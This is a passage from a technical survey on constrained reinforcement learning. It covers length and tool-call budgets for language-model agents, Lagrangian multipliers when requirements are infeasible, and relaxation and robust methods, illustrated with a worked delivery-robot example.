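The assumption about accuracy is also doubtful, since long reasoning can go wrong. The paper's experiments include an earlier length reward that *LACONIC* describes as having a fixed penalty coefficient. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward gave higher accuracy than ordinary PPO on all four test sets and used fewer tokens. On MATH500, for example, it reached 82.6% with 2,395 tokens, while PPO reached 81.4% with 2,771. A length penalty can evidently raise accuracy, either by removing harmful excess text or by changing how training proceeds.

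*Not All Tokens Matter* reports a larger saving from a reward that mainly penalises tokens a separate model classifies as unimportant. Combining this reward with the changing schedule gave 82.2% on the same test with 894 tokens.

### Do hard budgets beat penalties?

Yang and colleagues claim that hard constraints "fundamentally outperform" penalties for controlling answer length. As evidence, they compare against two runs with a penalty equal to the answer's length divided by the maximum length. Accuracy had a weight of 2 in one run and 5 in the other. Both runs collapsed to very short answers, almost none of them correct.

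The objective alone does not explain the second collapse. If each of three problems takes a third of the maximum length, an attempt loses 1/3 of a point and a correct answer earns 5/3, so an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one in five. Unless the model was solving fewer than one in five of its training problems, the best policy was to keep trying to solve them, and training failed to find that policy.

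The pattern across studies suggests a different cause from the one Yang and colleagues propose.

| Training run | Can a wrong answer within the budget score higher by being shorter? | Did training collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' two penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Average budget with the standard Lagrangian cost | Yes | Yes, then recovered |
| LACONIC | No | No |
| LEASH, fixed and adaptive weights | No | No |

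The constrained method in the second row collapsed despite having a budget and a multiplier, while LEASH's runs with fixed weights, which are plain penalties, did not collapse. The collapsed runs all rewarded the model for making wrong answers ever shorter. We can't conclude from these four sets of runs that this reward caused the collapse, because the models, weights and training data also differed. A direct test would add a floor at zero to Yang and colleagues' penalty and change nothing else.

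Their result shows that a shared budget is a stable and simple way to shorten answers, but they compared it with only two settings of one crude penalty. All these experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics.

More recent designs combine the two ideas. *HMPO* (2026) sets each question's budget from the median length of the correct answers in its group, and lowers the reward smoothly as length increases. *ARCHER* (2026) penalises only the length above a maximum, and presents this as better suited to small models than treating every overlong answer as a failure.

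### A clock for language models

Like Pardo and colleagues' agents, a model with a token limit needs to know how much of its budget is left. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) insert a special marker into the model's text after each eighth of the budget. During training, the length part of the reward is highest when the answer uses exactly the whole budget. It falls slowly for shorter answers and 16 times as fast for longer ones, reaching zero at 25% over budget. This reward is better suited to meeting a deadline than to saving money, because answers that finish early also lose reward.

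The researchers trained the model in stages, with budgets falling from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the last, the share of answers it finished within a 2,000-token budget rose from 47% to 87%, and its accuracy at that budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%. Training with the markers also produced higher accuracy than training without them. Eight markers, spaced in proportion to the budget, worked better than one every 50 or 250 tokens, perhaps because frequent markers interrupt the reasoning.

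### Agents that pay for tools

Language-model agents also use tools such as web search, and each call can cost money and take far longer than writing a few tokens. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives such an agent separate budgets for tool calls and tokens and includes the remaining budgets in the agent's state, much as Sauté RL does for robots.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points out that a cap on tool calls can cut off a long task that was going well, while a strong penalty early in training can teach the agent to avoid tools altogether. *RetroAgent* (2026), an agent that plans how to make chemicals, is penalized for excessive searching only when it succeeds. A completed plan scores 1 minus the penalties, while a failed attempt scores −1 however little it searched, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early.

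Penalising only overspending can encourage an agent to give up early. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that could avoid the penalty by stopping before it had solved the question. Its reward therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. The controller keeps its full reward if it stops early with a correct answer.

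Stating a budget in the instructions is much less reliable. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested several models and found that most called tools less often when the stated price rose, but still systematically exceeded their budget. Two of them often exceeded it even at prices above $50 per call. When the instructions only implied the cost, no model controlled its tool use, so the researchers also tested a policy with a built-in cap on calls.

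## What happens when the requirements cannot all be met?

Suppose the delivery robot's operator asks for an average of at least 9 deliveries and at most 70 Wh per mission. The best mixture of Slow and Fast averages only 8 deliveries on 70 Wh. Averaging 9 deliveries requires using Fast on three of every four missions, which raises the average energy use to 85 Wh. The request is infeasible, meaning that no policy or mixture of policies meets both limits.

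Four tests show how gracefully a robot handles such a request.

1. Size: how far does the robot miss each requirement, in that requirement's own units?
2. Order: does it give up the requirement that the operator would have given up?
3. Smoothness: does a slightly tighter limit change its behaviour only slightly?
4. Visibility: can the operator see what the robot will miss, and by how much, before relying on it?

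A robot can pass some of these tests and fail others. With a power limit, the hovering HAUV saved a lot of energy but held its position less often, a tradeoff only some operators would accept.

### The same request under each formulation

A fixed penalty does not use the numbers 9 and 70, so the result depends only on the weight. The table compares two weights with the two possible priority orders.

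| Formulation | Deliveries | Energy | Shortfall or excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.05 per Wh | 10 | 100 Wh | 30 Wh over |
| Penalty of 0.1 per Wh | 6 | 40 Wh | 3 deliveries short |
| Energy limit first | 8 | 70 Wh | 1 delivery short |
| Delivery target first | 9 | 85 Wh | 15 Wh over |

With a penalty of 0.1, the robot misses the delivery target by 3 and uses 30 Wh less than its energy limit allows. Tightening the limit changes nothing, because it is not part of training. The operator discovers the shortfall only by measuring the finished robot.

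When requirements are ranked in a strict order, the agent meets the higher one and gets as close as it can to the lower one. In this example, a small change in the limit also has only a small effect. If the energy limit ranks first and drops from 70 to 69 Wh, the robot loses 1/15 of a delivery. The drawback, as described earlier, is still that the agent won't give up any of the higher requirement for any gain in the lower one.

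Some constrained methods have an implicit order of priority. When no small update can bring the cost back within its limit, *Constrained Policy Optimization* updates the policy only to lower the cost, regardless of the effect on reward. Its experiments had a single limit, so they do not show which of two conflicting limits should come first.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy from recorded episodes and lets the operator request a return and a cost. During training, it pairs each impossible request with the recorded episode that has the highest return within the cost limit. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule. If the records contained the delivery robot's four policies, an operator who requested 9 deliveries on 70 Wh would get the Medium policy, which makes 7 deliveries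 on 65 Wh. This stays within the cost limit, but the operator would not be told about the shortfall unless someone added a warning.

With a Pareto set of policies, an operator can see that the requirements conflict before committing to a policy. Suppose the agent must make 9 deliveries on 70 Wh, but the policies on the front make either 8 deliveries on 70 Wh or 9 on 85 Wh. The operator can then decide whether to give up one delivery or find another 15 Wh.

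### Why the multipliers grow without end

With two limits, a Lagrangian method has one multiplier for missing deliveries and another for excess energy. Each multiplier rises in proportion to how far its limit is violated. Because this request's limits cannot both be met, the two multipliers can never both stop changing.

To see why, multiply a policy's deliveries by 15 and subtract its energy use in watt-hours. The result is −10 for Idle, 50 for Slow, 40 for Medium and 50 for Fast, and no mixture can exceed 50. The request needs 15 × 9 − 70 = 65. In every round of training, then,

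15 × (missing deliveries) + (excess energy) ≥ 15

where a surplus counts as negative. The multipliers add up these violations, so 15 times the delivery multiplier plus the energy multiplier rises by at least 15η per round, where η is the step size. At least one multiplier must therefore grow forever.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a simulated agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground. The multiplier on that requirement kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. A later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that the growing multiplier caused larger and larger changes to the policy.

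Both works fix this by turning the multipliers into shares that add up to 1, with one share for the task reward. Training then stayed stable, but the impossible limit still cannot be met, and any weight it gains comes from the task and the other limits. Dividing by 1 + λ in PPO-Lagrangian has a similar effect, since the task's share of each update shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

An agent can also neglect its task when it could meet all the limits. In the 2021 study, an agent given several limits at once learned a trivial behaviour that met them but neglected navigation. With a minimum success rate as an additional limit, the trained agent met every limit and reached its goal.

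### The average minimises squared violations

The multipliers never settle, but the average result over training does. Suppose both multipliers start at zero and use the same step size, η. After *T* rounds, each multiplier equals η × *T* × the average violation of its limit, or zero if the robot has met that limit on average. If the robot has averaged 0.8 missing deliveries and 3 Wh of excess energy, the next policy weights deliveries and energy in the ratio 0.8 to 3.

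These weights are proportional to the slopes of the sum of squared violations, since the slope of *v*² is 2*v*. Each new policy is therefore the one that reduces this sum fastest as it is mixed into the average. Later rounds move the average less and less, and it settles where the sum is smallest. Any ordinary task reward loses influence as the multipliers grow.

For the delivery robot, that point is on the line between Slow and Fast. If the robot makes 8 + *x* deliveries, it uses 70 + 15*x* Wh. The sum of squares is

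(1 − *x*)² + (15*x*)²

which is smallest at *x* = 1/226. If the software measures energy in kilowatt-hours, the second term becomes (0.015*x*)², and the smallest sum is at an *x* of almost exactly 1. The table also shows the result when the software divides each violation by its limit.

| Unit for violations | Average deliveries | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and Wh | 8.0 | 70 Wh |
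| Percentage of each limit | 8.2 | 73 Wh |
| Deliveries and kWh | 9.0 | 85 Wh |

A change of units therefore reverses which requirement the robot drops. Unequal step sizes have the same effect, because each step size acts as a weight on the squared violation of its requirement. These settings decide the order in which the robot drops its requirements.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) treat the limits as a target region and return a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. They prove that the mixture's average result approaches the achievable point closest to that region, whether or not the region is reachable. They keep the norm of the multiplier vector at 1 or less, so the multipliers cannot grow indefinitely.

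In *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, Dai and Zhang (2021) study convex optimisation without a learning agent. The method adds a penalty on squared constraint violations to the usual Lagrange multipliers. When the constraints conflict, the multipliers are unbounded, but the solutions approach the smallest possible violation.

Both results are about averages or idealised problems. In the delivery example, the latest policy still switches between Slow and Fast, as it did with a single limit.

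### What a cap on the multipliers does

Many implementations cap the multipliers, as Wang and colleagues did for their underwater vehicles. When the limits cannot all be met, the multiplier for a limit that stays broken rises to its cap and then acts as a fixed penalty weight. The other multiplier can still adjust until its own limit is met.

The robot averages 9 deliveries on 85 Wh if the delivery multiplier's cap is more than 15 times the energy multiplier's cap, and 8 deliveries on 70 Wh if it is less. With equal caps, the robot therefore meets the energy limit if energy is measured in watt-hours, but meets the delivery target if it is measured in kilowatt-hours. In both cases it meets one requirement fully and misses the other, whereas squaring the violations produces a compromise.

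A multiplier that reaches its cap can at least serve as a warning that a requirement may not be met. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* gives each budget its own multiplier and a permitted rate of overspending. Once training has settled, a budget whose multiplier is positive but below its cap is overspent at exactly the permitted rate. If the multiplier is at its cap, overspending may exceed that rate, so the operator should check that budget.

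### Impossible, or just not learned yet?

A rising multiplier shows that the robot is exceeding a limit, but not whether any policy could stay within it. For example, the ECO humanoid never learned to stay within its self-collision limit, although an earlier policy had done so.

For the delivery robot, the calculation with 50 and 65 proves that the request is impossible. If a problem is small and someone knows exactly how the environment behaves, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can show before training whether all the requirements can be met. Nobody has such a complete model for a real robot, so a failed training run is only evidence, not proof, that a limit cannot be met.

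When limits apply at every moment, a robot can be within them but already certain to break them. Suppose the delivery robot must never run out of charge away from its depot. If it has 8 Wh left and needs 10 Wh to get home, it has not broken the limit yet, but it cannot avoid breaking it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, the states that meet the limits now, from the feasible set, the states from which the current policy will keep meeting them.

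Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish the real-world limit from the one the designer uses in training or planning. The real limit is hard to compute with because it applies forever, so designers often replace it with a condition on the next few steps. A state is initially feasible if some policy can meet this condition now, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will always exist.

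A vehicle that has to brake before an obstacle illustrates two causes of failure. The first is an inadequately trained policy. A policy trained for only 50 steps drove into states from which it could no longer stop in time, while one trained for 10,000 steps largely avoided them. The second is a planning horizon that is too short. A conventional planner that looked only five steps ahead also braked too late, although its optimisation was not at fault, and the remedy was to look further ahead.

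A better condition uses one number to account for all future steps. For the delivery robot, this could be the remaining charge minus the charge it needs to get home, which must never fall below zero. The robot can then refuse an errand before leaving, instead of finding out partway through that it can't finish and still get home. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys methods that estimate which states lead to violations. One of these methods, RESPO, can also rank several hard and soft limits, and its designers used it to steer simulated drones through a tunnel.

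### Relaxing a limit at a stated price

Once a request turns out to be impossible, someone has to loosen it. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training do this at a price that the operator sets in advance. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents. For a single cost, the problem is to

maximise *J*(π) − *h*(*u*) subject to *J*c(π) ≤ *d* + *u*

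where *u* is the amount by which training loosens the limit *d*, and *h*(*u*) is the price of doing so. Training loosens the limit until the next unit would cost as much as it gains. At that point the multiplier equals the slope of *h*, so it stays finite even if the original limit was impossible.

Suppose the delivery robot maximises deliveries minus a penalty, and the penalty for exceeding its energy limit by *u* Wh is *u*²/300 deliveries. The next watt-hour then adds about *u*/150 deliveries to the penalty.

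| Original limit | Amount added | Energy used | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Wh | 0 | 100 Wh | 10 |
| 70 Wh | 10 Wh | 80 Wh | 8.67 |
| 5 Wh | 30 Wh | 35 Wh | 5 |

Even Idle uses 10 Wh, so the limit of 5 Wh cannot be met. An ordinary constrained method would let its multiplier grow without bound. This method finds a usable policy and reports that it needed 30 Wh more than the limit, so the operator can see the conflict.

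The second row shows the drawback: the robot can keep to a limit of 70 Wh, but training still loosens it to 80 Wh because the extra deliveries outweigh the penalty for loosening it. That may be acceptable for an electricity budget, but not for a battery that holds only 70 Wh. Making the penalty ten times as large still leaves an excess of 1 Wh.

The robot's behaviour also depends on how the penalty for exceeding the limit grows with the excess. Hounie and colleagues show that a penalty proportional to the excess is equivalent to a fixed penalty on each watt-hour used, as long as the robot uses at least its original limit. The robot would go from 70 to 100 Wh at a penalty of 0.05 deliveries per watt-hour, but stay at 70 Wh at 0.1. With a squared penalty, each further watt-hour adds a larger penalty than the last, so the robot's behaviour changes gradually.

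For the original request of 9 deliveries on 70 Wh, the operator can set a penalty for each violation that grows with the square of its size. If using 15 Wh too much counts the same as missing one delivery, the robot averages 8.5 deliveries on 77.5 Wh. This is the same kind of compromise as before, but the operator has chosen it instead of letting the units of measurement determine it.

Ding and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to spend as much time as possible in one area and a minimum time in each of two others. They deliberately chose minimum times that could not both be met. Under a constrained method without relaxation, the robot never monitored the main area. With relaxation, it divided its time among all three areas, and raising the penalty for relaxation reduced how much the requirements were relaxed. The problems were small, and a less stable version of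 the algorithm kept oscillating when the penalty was low.

Some wireless networks, like robots, need such a compromise. NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2024) note in *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies With Graph Neural Networks* that enforcing every performance requirement in these networks leads to catastrophic performance.

### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

A limit that the robot can meet during training can become impossible to meet later, for instance if the robot moves to a building with thicker carpets. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the designer prepares for this by specifying an uncertainty set, which is a range of ways the environment might behave, and training for the worst case within it (Bossens, 2023, *Robust Lagrangian And Adversarial Policy Gradient For Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*).

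Suppose carpets could raise the delivery robot's energy use by up to 20%. To stay within 70 Wh in the worst case, it may average only 70/1.2 = 58.3 Wh on ordinary floors, which is enough for 7.2 deliveries instead of 8. The robot could make 8 deliveries on 70 Wh on ordinary floors, but not with this guarantee. Robust training thus gives up some performance under ordinary conditions to make a limit more dependable. If the uncertainty set is too wide, it also creates conflicts that would never occur in practice.

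The worst case is also hard to define, because the conditions that most reduce the return may not be those that lead to the largest constraint violations. Bossens criticises an earlier method for not protecting the full constrained objective, which combines the return and the constraints, and proposes two algorithms in response. The theory is still developing, in papers such as *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025).

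### When one multiplier changes the weight of another limit

Even feasible limits can interfere with one another. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO, which normalises each attempt's score against a group of attempts from the same starting point. A designer can combine the reward and costs and then normalise the total, or normalise each signal before combining them.

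If the designer combines the signals first, the weight that each normalised signal receives is

λ · σ / σ_total

where λ is the signal's multiplier, σ its standard deviation within the group and σ_total the standard deviation of the combined score. A signal that varies a lot gets more weight than its multiplier suggests. The total also depends on every multiplier, so changing one changes the weights of all the others.

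Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. In one group of attempts, the signals for these three tasks have standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 1 and vary independently. The multipliers, including one for the goal, add up to 1, and the lava multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

| Signal | Multiplier | Weight if combined first | Weight if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
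| Goal | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.56 → 0.27 | 0.60 → 0.45 |
| Lava | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.74 → 0.95 | 0.20 → 0.40 |
| Battery | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.37 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.15 |

The battery's weight falls by half if the designer combines the signals first, but only by a quarter otherwise. The quarter drop remains because the multipliers must add up to 1. Within a single group, the battery and goal keep the same relative weights. But standard deviations differ between groups, so the change can also alter the direction of the update across a whole batch.

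Girgis and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of 100 squares, a fifth of them lava. The battery lost 5% of its charge per step, and the robot could recharge by standing still. The limits allowed the robot to step on lava up to 1% of the time and to have less than 10% charge up to 1% of the time. Over five training runs, the version that normalised first was more stable, and both its violation rates rose towards the 1% limit. The other version pushed both rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though its multipliers were small.

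A test with fixed weights showed a similar difference in smoothness. When the designer combined the signals first, even a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated steps onto lava. Normalising the signals before combining them let the designer adjust the lava rate gradually and gave a higher success rate.

The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, requiring 99% compliance with rules on collisions, driving direction and staying in the drivable area. The table gives results for real scenes from a difficult test set.

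| Model | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

No model reached 99% on either rule in the table, but the trade-offs differed. The version that normalised first made less progress but stayed in the drivable area more often. In the version that combined first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum during training, yet compliance stayed below target while progress kept improving. That version fails the test of order because it fell short on the drivable area instead of giving up progress.

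Normalising first does not help when a limit is impossible to meet. Girgis and colleagues warn that one such limit could completely stall progress on the others, possibly because their costs only record whether an attempt broke a limit. If every attempt in a group breaks it, they all have the same cost, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Meanwhile, the limit's multiplier keeps reducing the weight of the other signals.

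### How few experiments go past the feasible range

Most researchers choose limits that their agents can meet. When Girgis and colleagues trained language models on school mathematics, they required 75%, 90% or 95% correct answers depending on the model's size, because a higher target might have been infeasible. This is sensible for training a useful model, but it doesn't test what happens when the limits can't be met, which is where the formulations differ most.

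Experiments that tighten a limit usually keep it loose enough to be met. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for agents that see through a camera, PPO-Lagrangian kept close to each limit and earned gradually less reward as the limits tightened. This does not show what would happen if the limits were too tight to meet.

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained a coding model with a budget for the average number of clarifying questions per task. Budgets above 1 question had no effect. At 0.5 and 0.75, the multiplier rose early and then settled. The single run at 0.25 exceeded its budget in testing, and the model never met a budget of zero within 80 rounds of training. Zero was possible in principle, since a model can avoid asking questions, but a single question on any task would exceed the budget.

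In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a simulated racing agent exceeded its cost limit at each of the three settings tested, 15, 25 and 35. Its average cost late in training was 43.8 with a limit of 25 and 42.5 with a limit of 15, so tightening the limit hardly changed its behaviour. However, the limits of 15 and 35 had only one run each, another training setting also differed, and the results do not show whether any policy could have met the limits.

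The clearest tests of impossible limits used the simulated agent that must never touch the ground and the simulated robots with conflicting monitoring times. Neither test involved energy or wear. ECO varied its energy limit to find a workable setting, not to compare how different formulations failed.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a robot with a known Pareto front and tightening its energy limit in small steps, from loose to clearly impossible, while still requiring a minimum speed. At each step, they would train each formulation several times and report the speed, the measured power and how often the robot fell. They would also need to repeat the test with energy in different units, since a method whose priorities depend on the units could seem to cope well in one laboratory and fail in another.
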